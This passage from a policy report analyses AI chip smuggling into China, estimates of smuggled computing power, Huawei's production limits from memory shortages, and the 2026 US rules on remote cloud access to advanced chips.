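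None of these charges has yet led to a conviction. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left all his posts at the company (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors had not accused Supermicro itself of wrongdoing when they brought the charges (Fortune, 2026).

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, first came under suspicion because it had imported far more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia listed the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 could have been in storage or at another site, so the gap does not prove that any chips went to China. Still, more than a third of the chips are unaccounted for, which is reason to question the company further. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's ownership and found a complex network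 of owners who may have ties to China.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors connected the two cases. They charged a Chinese citizen, Sam Shao, with conspiring with Liaw and Chang to send servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide who the servers were for. In the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), a prosecutor says some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Liaw is awaiting trial, while Shao and Chang are fugitives. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, according to Oreskovic's *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (2026). The charges do not accuse Nvidia of direct involvement. Nvidia had already stopped supplying Megaspeed, and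 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that the company finds it hard to control what its customers' customers do.

### Estimating the total

Epoch AI's April 2026 study uses cases like these to estimate how much smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then be sold in China, so the study estimates the total twice, once from chips leaving the supply chain and once from sales in China.

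The diversion estimate starts from a list of twelve cases involving about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Two unproven cases, Supermicro (141,000 H100 equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up about nine-tenths of that total. Only one entry, for 1,776 H100s from Hao Global, cites a plea deal.

Epoch AI then adjusts the list for mistakes and omissions. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It reduces the total by about a fifth in case the reports are wrong, then divides it by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators and journalists have detected. Its central guess for that share is 25%, which it supports with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It expects a higher detection rate for chips than for drugs, because catching a repeat smuggler can expose years of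 earlier deals.

A rough calculation uses the middle of each range. Discounting the list for uncertain deliveries leaves about 191,000 H100e, and then discounting for wrong reports leaves 153,000. Dividing by 0.25 gives about 610,000. The full calculation is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. Its median is 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

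Almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. Epoch AI puts the rate between 10% and 80%, with 90% confidence, although a note in the same study gives 10% to 60%. In the rough calculation, a 10% rate gives 1.5 million H100e and an 80% rate gives 190,000. There is no evidence about chips that shows which rate is closer to the true one.

The December indictment also raises the possibility that the estimate counts some chips twice, which could happen if Supermicro servers went to Megaspeed. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case as separate, and the new charges include no allegation that they are the same. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also in the Supermicro total, the rough estimate would drop to about 430,000.

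Epoch AI estimates resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that most handle between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then raises the total to include chips that bypass these sellers, assuming that about 82% of chips pass through them. The resulting median is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

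Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to diversion, and reaches a main estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's computing power and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's computing power. Averaging also makes the final range narrower than either simulation's range. This narrowing is justified only if the two estimates err for different reasons, but they rely on some of the same news reports. Epoch AI also calls it almost certain that the true figure is above 300,000, which is hard to reconcile with a diversion range that starts at 180,000.

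Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024. ChinaTalk combined that figure with its own simulation for 2025.

| H100e smuggled | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
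| 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

ChinaTalk's total is higher than the sum of the first two medians because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100, although some were weaker A100s. The estimates are closer in number of chips, at 378,000 for the earlier two combined and 466,000 for Epoch AI. Much of the remaining difference comes from Epoch AI's assumption that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, such as the B200, which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

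The similarity of these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the resale part of its own. The estimates are also sensitive to news. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 because of the Supermicro indictment, and another large case could raise it again.

Even an exact count of smuggled chips would not give a displacement rate, because that also requires knowing how much computing the controls blocked. Smuggled chips may also be less useful than legal ones. Nvidia does not service them, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster running. The Chinese developer DeepSeek may have managed this. The news site The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, and an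 American official later told Reuters that the company had such chips. Buyers also pay more for smuggled chips, perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

### The H20 ban as a test

From April to July 2025, a ban stopped Chinese companies from legally buying Nvidia's H20. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers sold them at least $1 billion of other Nvidia chips during that time. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, equivalent to 44,000 H100s. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of them.

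For running finished models, the smuggled chips probably replaced only a small part of what buyers had lost. Measured in H100e, they look like a complete substitute for the H20s, of which Nvidia had sold 224,000 H100e in at most sixteen months, or at least 42,000 every three months on average. But H100e ignores memory, which was the H20's strength. Counted in chips, the smugglers supplied 24,000 where Nvidia had been selling at least 280,000.

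It is also unclear how much of the smuggling the ban caused, because the *Financial Times* didn't report how much smugglers were selling before it. Epoch AI estimates 480,000 H100e for 2025, an average of 120,000 a quarter. If that estimate is right, the reported $1 billion would be below average for a quarter. Blackwell chips were also becoming widely available around then, which would have increased smuggling even without the ban. The $1 billion may also include some of the $510 million of Supermicro servers that allegedly went to China in the first weeks of the ban, as part of a scheme that had begun in 2024.

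The reporting shows that an organised market could move about $1 billion of chips in three months, and that the most popular smuggled chip was the B200, which is many times more powerful than the H20. Smugglers take much the same risk whichever chip they carry, so they have reason to carry the stronger one. A ban on a weak legal chip can therefore push some buyers towards a much stronger illegal one. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the H20 ban in July, which suggests that some buyers treat H20s and smuggled chips as alternatives. But China then restricted H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

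### Buying through a foreign subsidiary

A Chinese company can also have a subsidiary abroad, for example in Malaysia, buy the chips. The chips never enter China, and engineers in China use them over the internet. In ChinaTalk's table, most such chips would count as remote use.

American rules have required a licence for such sales since November 2023. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule absorbed the requirement for the most powerful chips. When the American government decided not to enforce that rule, it became unclear whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that it did. The bureau also said that, until further notice, data centres could keep using and servicing the chips they already had, as long as they followed the other rules.

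The agency presented this as a clarification of an existing rule. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) describes it as closing a gap that Chinese firms had used legally for about a year. Either way, the rule would have done little to restrict sales if sellers believed it was suspended.

Nobody has published a reliable count of these purchases. Tom's Hardware cites one unnamed source, who told the *South China Morning Post* that the number was probably in the hundreds of thousands. The headline refers to chips, but the text refers to servers. An AI server typically holds eight chips, so 200,000 B200 servers would be about 4 million H100e, a fifth of the world total and more than ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese companies. So the source more likely meant chips, and 200,000 B200s would be 500,000 H100e, about half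 of ChinaTalk's figure for remote use.

Trade figures do not show whether chips are going to smugglers, to Chinese subsidiaries or to data centres that rent to anyone. AI chip shipments to Malaysia rose by 366% when the authorities there began to crack down on smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware, which suggests that subsidiaries could explain the rise.

The November 2026 rule makes the buyer's true owner less important, because its licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries covers every buyer without an American headquarters or parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Smugglers will probably look for routes that the rule leaves open, such as India, which appears in the C4ADS shipping records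 but is not one of the five countries. They could also use the exception for American companies, since ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor were both based in the United States.

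## Have Chinese-made chips filled the gap?

Nvidia says it once had 95% of China's AI chip market, but the research firm IDC put its share at 55% in 2025. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, expects $12 billion in revenue from them in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and may take the largest share of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. Another research firm, TrendForce, forecast that Chinese suppliers would take about half of the high-end market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

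Yet Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Both figures can be right, because market share covers only sales inside China, while the 4% compares the two companies' total output. If Beijing barred foreign chips, Huawei and its Chinese rivals would have the whole Chinese market without making any more chips. Huawei's $12 billion is also only about twelve days of revenue for Nvidia's data-centre business, which took in $89 billion in one quarter, according to ifeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

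| Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Average H100e per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 | 15% |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 4% |

Huawei makes about four-fifths of China's domestic AI computing power, so adding the other Chinese firms would bring the total to roughly 1.1 million H100e. If Chinese buyers had been free to buy a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would have received 2.3 million H100e. On that assumption, domestic chips fill at most half the gap. The domestic total is still more than twice ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

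Advertised speeds probably make Huawei's chips look better than they are. Its current chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as the H100 on 8-bit numbers. It reaches the H100's 8-bit speed only by working with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise. Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia chips.

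Huawei partly compensates by linking more chips. One of its systems connects 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, but Tom's Hardware reports that it uses nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system.

### Why memory limits Huawei

An AI chip does its arithmetic on a piece of silicon called a logic die. When a model is generating an answer, the logic die often has to wait for the model's weights to arrive from memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shortens the wait because its stacks sit right beside the logic die, connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. These wires have to be so short that the HBM must go in the same package as the logic die. Customers cannot add HBM later, so a factory without it cannot finish the chips, even if it has plenty of logic dies.

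Huawei was short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to make enough logic dies that year for 1 million of Huawei's 910C chips and almost half a million of the older 910B. But they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 chips because it could not get enough HBM for the rest.

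Even that number depended on a stockpile of foreign memory. The United States announced controls on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. In between, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China. Together with earlier shipments and those from other suppliers, this gave Chinese buyers about 13 million stacks. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. Patel and colleagues blame the stockpiling on the months of public discussion before the rule.

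Some HBM also arrived after the deadline. Patel and colleagues found that two distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, had supplied non-functional chips with HBM attached. They think that this trade stopped after they exposed it but that other smuggling could continue. Epoch AI estimates the quantity from unusual jumps in the two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's production for the year will come from four sources of memory:

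| Source of memory | Chip | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

Half of these chips contain no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR around more ordinary memory, which moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. The two chips have the same logic die. The 950PR suits the first stage of answering a question, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads, and the 950DT suits the second, when the chip writes the answer. So Huawei has found a substitute for HBM, but only for the first stage. Patel and colleagues' dismissal of slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models now looks too strong.

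### Forecasts to 2031

Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will expand its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could then make around 1 million H100e a year, or about 1% of Nvidia's output.

| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
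| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The memory shortage eases, but Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. American controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can therefore fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan.

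Smuggling would not close the gap either. Even if Huawei spent more than $40 billion to smuggle in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply it in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in 2030. That would require more than five times the Chinese HBM capacity expected at the end of 2028, and would still be less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected 2028 output. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies in its 2030 AI chip, two years after Nvidia is expected to do so with denser dies. By 2031, Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a far more advanced manufacturing process.

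These projections could understate Huawei's output because the 1% figure leaves out chips with slower memory, which provide about two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Huawei's published plans do not include more of these chips, but it could change those plans in a shortage. Huawei's projected output is also somewhat closer to Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, at about 3% in 2028.

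Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with the HBM they expected CXMT to produce, about 2 million stacks. Epoch AI's figure for chips using Chinese HBM is close to this, at 240,000. Its total of 1.5 million is higher because it adds slower memory, smuggling and what was left of the stockpile, which Patel and colleagues had expected to be gone by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues are sometimes cited for a forecast of more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that was their estimate of what Huawei could make if it had HBM for every logic die.

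### Logic dies from Taiwan

Many of Huawei's logic dies were foreign too. TSMC cannot legally make AI chips for Huawei, but Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from it, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through a shell company, Sophgo.

Huawei's 910B chip uses one die and its 910C uses two. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. These would have needed between 2 million and 2.3 million dies. The dies from TSMC could have supplied all of them, with some left over to cover failures in assembly, but SMIC made some of the dies. A teardown of a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

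Much of the output counted as Chinese in those years therefore came from Huawei assembling diverted foreign parts under its own name. ChinaTalk's count of 904,000 H100e of Chinese-made chips has the same problem. SMIC has since expanded, and Patel and colleagues expected it to have enough capacity to replace TSMC's dies by the end of 2025. No Chinese company could yet replace the foreign HBM on the same scale.

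TSMC still helps Huawei indirectly. The Chinese phone makers Oppo and Xiaomi can lawfully have their chips made in Taiwan, which leaves more of SMIC's capacity free for Huawei's Ascend chips. Patel and colleagues also believe that Huawei still uses shell companies to get networking chips and ordinary processors from TSMC, which would also free capacity at SMIC.

### Do controls speed up the substitute?

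Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that the controls helped Chinese competitors. In April he called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). On this view, if Chinese developers keep using Nvidia chips, they will keep writing software for them and Huawei will struggle to win customers. Nvidia has a lot of money at stake. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on foreign data centres alone could cost it $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year.

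The Trump administration made a similar argument when it allowed H200 sales. It also stood to gain from them, since it collects a 25% tariff on the chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that earlier Nvidia sales were needed to restart Chinese exports of rare earth minerals and magnets.

Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, including many Chinese ones, has less to gain from chip sales. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that American controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, but this correlation cannot show how fast production would have grown without the controls.

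Patel and colleagues reply that China's drive for self-sufficiency is older than the controls and will continue whatever the United States sells. In the meantime, they argue, sales "bail them out until domestic production ramps". SemiAnalysis, which sells research rather than chips, would have let China buy the weak H20 but nothing better until Chinese firms could make a real competitor in large numbers.

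Two American think tanks also favor strict controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. Selling China the B30A, a scaled-down version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would cut that ratio to less than four.

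Huawei already has orders for its chips but is short of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it needs to make them. For now, an imported chip therefore mostly adds to China's total computing power. If Huawei were short of customers instead, each Nvidia chip sold in China could displace a Huawei chip, and the total might hardly change.

Huang's argument is stronger over a longer period. Nvidia's software improved because leading AI companies used it heavily and exposed its faults. Epoch AI thinks that Chinese developers could improve Huawei's software in the same way, and that the controls push them to try. More sales also give Huawei more money to invest. A ban on finished chips, by itself, protects Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor, but the controls on HBM and lithography machines make it harder for them to meet demand. So far, these limits on production have mattered more than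 Huawei's added incentive to expand.

### The H200 as a test

The January 2026 rule on H200 exports was a chance to see what China would do if it could buy a good Nvidia chip. Besides limiting performance and volume, the Bureau of Industry and Security required sellers to certify that exports would not delay American orders or use factory capacity needed for American customers. Buyers had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. The rule eased licence review only for users in China and Macau, so exports to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

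The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It also contains a type of HBM that American companies cannot sell to China separately. A buyer of H200s gets HBM, the bottleneck input, inside a finished product, much as German manufacturers imported gas in the form of ammonia. At 141 gigabytes each, 100,000 H200s hold 14 million gigabytes of HBM, about 60% of the HBM in all the chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to build with Chinese HBM in 2026.

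Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS smuggling estimate, expected China to buy many H200s. He forecast that Chinese companies would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. H200s would supply about 60% of it and Huawei's domestic production about 25%. The rest would come from smuggling and from Ascend chips made illegally abroad. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as the earlier B200 does, his forecast implies about 480,000 H200s. He warned that his estimates were rough.

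Sales have been much lower. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing let in only small batches. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in August, H200s for China brought in under $890 million, less than 1% of its data-centre revenue. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them, but gave no reason.

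The two quarters total less than $3.3 billion, which would buy at most 110,000 H200s at an assumed $30,000 per chip. That is under a quarter of the number implied by Grunewald's forecast. Huawei, meanwhile, is on course to make about four times as much computing power as he expected, partly by using slower memory.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports a much larger number of H200s, citing two unnamed sources who said that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval. If so, Chinese companies may have bought more than Grunewald predicted without being able to use them. But Nvidia's reported sales of $3.3 billion would then come to only $5,500 per chip, while Epoch AI puts the price of a B300 at about $40,000. Either the count is too high or most of the chips are missing from the sales figure.

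Demand for H200s in China was high despite Beijing's caution. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, roughly $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Officials had told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running them. This gave Chinese developers some of the computing power they lacked while keeping most of the market for domestic suppliers.

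That counts against the claim that sales would keep China dependent. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. Huang's supporters could answer that the offer came too late, after years of controls had led China to distrust American suppliers. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* partly supports this answer, describing a widespread view in China that imported chips are useful but leave the country vulnerable because Washington can cut off the supply at will. The H200 episode cannot show what China would have done if the United States had never imposed controls.

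Chinese companies are still ordering Nvidia chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. That is twice the number of AI chips Huawei will make in 2026, though the orders may not be filled, and Beijing could block these cards too. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each approved company may buy up to 100,000 H200s but must keep most of them outside mainland China.

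## What changes when chips are rented instead of shipped?

A chip in Malaysia can still do a Chinese company's work, because only data and results have to cross the border. From 2009 until November 2026, American export law mostly did not restrict such arrangements. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, the agency counted shipping hardware abroad, sending software code and offering code for download as exports. It did not count letting a foreigner use software on an American server, provided that the user could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology, and a company that rents a chip receives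 only the output of its calculations.

Shipping the chip to Malaysia was still an export. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that BIS could have made the sale conditional on who would later rent the chip, but had not used this power. BIS had far less power over data centres inside the United States, because selling a chip to an American company for domestic use is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent.

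### The known deals

In December 2025 the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which President Trump had said American companies would not sell to China. The chips provide about 37,500 H100-equivalents (H100e), at 2.5 each. The price is $80,000 per chip, twice Epoch AI's estimate of the newer B300's purchase price, though the rent presumably also covers buildings, electricity and staff.

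INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 chips of the same Blackwell generation in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips elsewhere in Southeast Asia. At least eleven organisations linked to the Chinese state had also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Tan expects Chinese customers to use much of the computing capacity being built in the region, which they have reserved on five- to seven-year contracts.

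Lawyers and officials treated most of these arrangements as legal. Tan called them "perfectly legal" in May 2026 and said that renting from data centres inside the United States was legal too. But in its November 2026 rule, BIS made several assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that had served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable". If BIS is right, some providers were breaking the law while believing they were obeying it.

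It is also hard for outsiders to tell renting from smuggling. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singapore company whose chips Nvidia could not fully account for, is suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies as well. A chip missing from an inspection might be in China, or in another country and used remotely by a Chinese customer.

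### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. King reached the upper figure by taking all the advanced AI chips sold and subtracting those that Chinese companies could not have rented.

| Step in the upper estimate | H100e left |
|---|---|
| Advanced AI chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
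| Without sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips | 16 million |
| Without computing set aside for leading American AI developers | 11 million |
| After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The last row is everything available to rent worldwide. It would be the right answer only if Chinese companies had rented all of it.

King based the lower figure on deals that journalists had reported, and thinks the truth is probably near this low end if the reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's median estimate for remote use, about a million H100e, is also near the low end. But both estimates depend heavily on what reporters happened to find and would miss the same secret deals.

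King calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud computing could add more than 60% to the computing power Chinese companies have themselves. The percentage depends on how many chips they already have. ChinaTalk counts about 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China, and renting another 670,000 would add 37% to that total.

BIS did not say how much computing its rule was meant to stop, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out. Without that figure, nobody can judge whether a later fall in rentals is large or small.

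### What a renter gives up

Some military systems, such as autonomous weapons and those that make decisions during a battle, need their chips close by, so renting doesn't work for them. But Tan judges rented computing more than sufficient for training leading models, analysing intelligence and most commercial work. These include the uses that worry American officials most, and for those uses a rented chip is close to a perfect substitute for a shipped one.

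Renting gives a Chinese company a much less secure supply of chips than owning them. A company that owns chips in China keeps them whatever Washington decides next, but one with a seven-year rental contract can lose access to them in a few months if the American government changes the rules for its provider, which may now be happening.

The renter also has to send its data to a machine in another country. Cloud companies generally say they do not watch what their customers run, but they have the technical means to. American law also lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies have preferred data centres in third countries to those in the United States, although there is little information about the American ones.

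These weaknesses are an argument for leaving rental alone. While Chinese developers use American clouds, the United States may learn something about their work and can still cut them off in a crisis, though Tan notes that it can do so only once. The argument against is that a company keeps the models it trains in the meantime, even if it later loses access to the chips.

### From a House bill to a Commerce rule

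The House of Representatives first passed a Remote Access Security Act in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. In January 2026 the House passed a revised version by 369 votes to 22. The bill would widen the legal meaning of "export" to include remote access to computing. It would give BIS the authority to ban rentals, including those from data centres inside the United States, and to punish providers that disobeyed, but it would not ban any rentals by itself.

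Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in the export controls. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the American think tank IST, described remote access as a "path of least resistance" for companies that cannot buy the chips. It also pointed out that enforcement officials, who had mostly checked shipments, would have to track who uses computing power over months and years.

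The bill was still waiting in the Senate in July 2026 when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored nearly as well on benchmarks as the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A senior White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best chips illegally and also using them remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. A few days later, BIS enforcement staff began a review, according to *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). They listed countries with black markets that move chips into China. They also listed countries where Chinese companies use chips remotely, which was unusual for an enforcement office because remote use was not illegal.

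Kimi K3 is weaker evidence about chip rental than the reaction suggests. The official's accusation covered both smuggled and rented chips, and the official did not establish how much of the model's training used either.

The Commerce Department had earlier shelved its own draft rules, including one to limit sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Stanciuc also reports doubts about whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could regulate cloud deals at all, since Congress had built its powers around the movement of goods. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule it released in mid-November. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres*, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) that they had never seen this before.

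The rule controls the chip instead of the rental, which avoids much of the doubt about legal powers. A company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing to Chinese customers. Wiley concludes that this narrows the 2009 position considerably but does not fully overturn it.

### How much computing is too much

The licence requirement starts above 12,000,000 TPP, added up over the chips involved. One H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is

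12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

At 2.5 H100e per chip, the limit is about 300 B200s, or 38 servers with the usual eight chips each. Tencent's Japanese deal is roughly 50 times that limit, and INF Tech's Indonesian deal is nearly 8 times.

The limit looks low enough to stop a customer from renting a large training cluster. Tan wrote that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to fine-tune, or adjust, an existing leading model but far too few to train a new one. A customer just under the limit would have about an eighth as many.

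Customers could try to avoid the limit by renting 300 chips from each of many data centres. Tan had warned that customers could spread a training run over several sites to hide its size. Under the rule, data centres count as one if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging results, so a customer that spreads one training run over several sites would probably need links that bring those sites under a single limit.

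Unlike training, answering users' questions can be split among unconnected sites, because each can hold its own copy of a finished model. To match Tencent's deal, a company would need about 50 such sites, which would be awkward and expensive but perhaps not impossible. The provision therefore restricts training more tightly than it restricts running finished models. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule counts them together, and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest.

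### Which customers and which chips count

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China. A company that declares its owners honestly therefore can't gain more access by renting through a foreign subsidiary. For example, ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore gets no more access than ByteDance itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres and chip exporters to check for indirect ownership too, but shell companies can hide a customer's owner and virtual private networks can disguise a user's location.

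Before the rule, a data centre could also have bought chips for local customers and rented them to a Chinese company a year later. Now that change of use needs a licence, and the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, even if they had no part in the original purchase. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the requirement, because the exception to American export rules for some foreign products with little American content does not apply here.

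Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a provider that needs new American chips every year but weaker for one that has bought all the chips it wants, so some existing rented computing could continue after the deadline.

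Some large rentals may still go ahead, because BIS will review applications case by case. A company that wanted to export the same chips to a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia would instead face a presumption of denial. How much computing the rule removes will depend on which rentals BIS approves.

### The exemption for recommendation systems

The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasons that these do not pose the same threat to national security.

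But computing is fungible, so the exemption could also help a company with work that is not exempt. A company like ByteDance needs chips both to recommend videos and to train language models. It could rent exempt chips abroad for the videos and use the chips this frees in China for the language models. How much computing a company could free depends on how much recommendation work it now does at home on chips suitable for training language models, and on whether it is willing to send its users' data abroad. Providers would also have to tell the two kinds of work apart, which is difficult if they do not look at what their customers run.

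### Five countries, and the route through America

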